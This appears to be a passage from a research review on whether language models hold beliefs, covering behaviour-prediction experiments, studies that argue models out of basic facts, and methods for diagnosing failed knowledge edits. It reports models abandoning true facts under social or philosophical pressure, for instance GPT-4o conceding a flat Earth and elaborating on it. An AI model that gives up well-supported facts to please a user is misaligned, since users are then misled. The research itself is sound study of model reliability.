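Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested beliefs by trying to predict behaviour. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher result. For each case they asked for 16 separate responses, of which three were probability judgments and 13 were decisions, such as whether to vote a player out or accept a bet.

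If a model has a belief about the case, one number should explain all 16 responses. Smolin and Wilder call this number z, a degree of belief between 0 and 1. The probability of saying yes to decision j is given by

logit P(yes) = α_j + β_j logit(z), where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)).

The number β_j must be positive, so a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. As a made-up example, suppose α is ln 4, or about 1.39, and β_j is 2 for one bet. A model with a degree of belief of one third then accepts the bet half the time. At 0.5 it accepts 80% of the time, and at 0.2 only 20%.

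After fitting these numbers on some cases, the researchers estimated z in new cases from part of a model's responses and predicted the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Weaker models were much less predictable. For the best models, asking for a probability gave over 90% of the predictive power of using all the other responses.

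The strongest models were also largely consistent when the wording changed. Accepting a bet at 2:1 odds, acting on any probability above one third, and treating a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm all call for the same decisions, but weaker models often treated them as different problems.

These results support the believer view, with two limits. The models formed their judgments from details in the prompt, so the experiment doesn't show that facts stored in the weights guide decisions as consistently. All the responses also came from the models' usual assistant character, so a simulator that always played the same sensible assistant would have produced the same results.

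To compare copies of the same model, Smolin and Wilder ran a further experiment in which Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 wrote five separate pieces of reasoning about each case and were asked for a probability several times after each one. About half of the variation in the answers for a case depended on which piece of reasoning the model started from. Copies of a model therefore share many beliefs but can reach different conclusions. A test of an edited model that reasons should sample several pieces of reasoning for each question, since only some of them may lead back to the old fact.

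### Arguing a model out of 2 + 2 = 4

In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) asked whether models have any beliefs that they protect. They chose five facts that many others depend on or are closely tied to: that the Earth is round, that evolution is true, that the Moon landings happened, that Madrid is the capital of Spain, and that 2 + 2 = 4. They tested eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors in February 2026, holding five conversations with each model about each fact.

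The user appealed to friendship and trust, argued that a model only repeats its training data, or used the model's earlier concessions against it, but offered no evidence against the facts. The older models usually gave way within three to eight turns. Some accepted Barcelona as the capital of Spain after agreeing that friends should trust each other. Several newer models resisted such appeals but gave way to philosophical arguments. They conceded that they could not independently verify their knowledge, then doubted particular facts on that basis.

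Every model gave up a tested fact at some point, but the study doesn't show how often. The researchers counted a model as giving up a fact if it did so in any of the five conversations, and they counted suspending judgment the same as asserting that the Earth is flat. They didn't have the same conversations with people or compare the five facts with trivial ones. The results show that none of these beliefs was completely secure, but they don't show that models hold all their beliefs equally weakly.

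They are also another reason not to demand complete resistance from implanted facts, since a user can argue a model out of basic arithmetic.

A model's behavior after it gives way is harder to interpret. Once GPT-4o had agreed that the Earth was flat, it described horizons as edges and explained that distant ships fade into haze. Its belief may have changed, or it may have begun to play a character who believes in a flat Earth, or it may have gone along with the user. Sokol and colleagues suggest checking whether the model's internal representation of the fact changes when the model agrees. But the chakra conversation shows that the representation could also change during role-play.

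### Finding out why an edit failed

Hase and colleagues point out that an edit may therefore fail to spread for at least three reasons. The method may have written the fact badly. The model may be poor at keeping any of its beliefs consistent. Or the model may be imitating its training text, so that there was never a single belief to edit. A wrong answer about the prime minister's wife could result from any of the three.

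The effect of the method is the easiest to isolate, because researchers can implant the same fact in the same model in several ways, as Slocum and colleagues did with SDF and AlphaEdit. The SDF models could usually apply the new facts in other tasks, so AlphaEdit's failures on those tasks were probably due mostly to the method.

To measure a model's own coherence, researchers need to test it without an edit. Zhong and colleagues found that unedited GPT-J failed about 60% of their multi-hop questions. *AGM-Bench* tested seven leading models on 2,400 artificial reasoning problems in which new information calls for a change of belief. The models usually accepted the information and avoided contradictions, but they also dropped beliefs that it didn't affect. After several revisions, they often held on to information that they should have withdrawn. No editing method was involved, so some of the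 incoherence in edited models may come from a general weakness in revising beliefs.

Testing whether an edited model holds a single belief requires asking it the same questions in different voices, such as those of an encyclopedia entry, a travel diary and an ordinary chat. Researchers would also need unedited facts for comparison. The Eiffel Tower's real location would be a poor choice because nearly every author places it in Paris, so even a model that only simulates different authors would answer consistently. Claims on which writers in the training data disagree would make a better comparison.

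| Unedited claims | Edited facts | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent in every voice | Inconsistent after one method but consistent after another | The method |
| Inconsistent even within one voice | Inconsistent even within one voice | The model's limited coherence |
| Consistent within each voice but different between voices | Consistent within each voice but different between voices | No single belief to edit |

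The last pattern could still mislead if the edit used only encyclopedia sentences, because even a model with beliefs of its own might then fail to apply the new fact in a diary. The documents used for the edit should therefore cover all the voices in the test. Researchers should also ask the model for its own view, because a model that believes the new fact can still write a diary for someone who rejects it.

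Smolin and Wilder's method could make the comparison more precise. After several hundred edits, researchers could ask the model for a probability, a bet and a practical decision about each new fact, then check whether a single number predicts all the responses. If it does for unedited facts but not for edited ones, the editing method is probably the cause. If a single number predicts the responses within each voice but differs between voices, the edited beliefs probably belong to characters.

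The believer view also suggests comparing a pretrained model with its chat version after the same edit. Both would first have to state the new fact equally reliably, because otherwise a difference in how far it spread might show only that one had learned it better.
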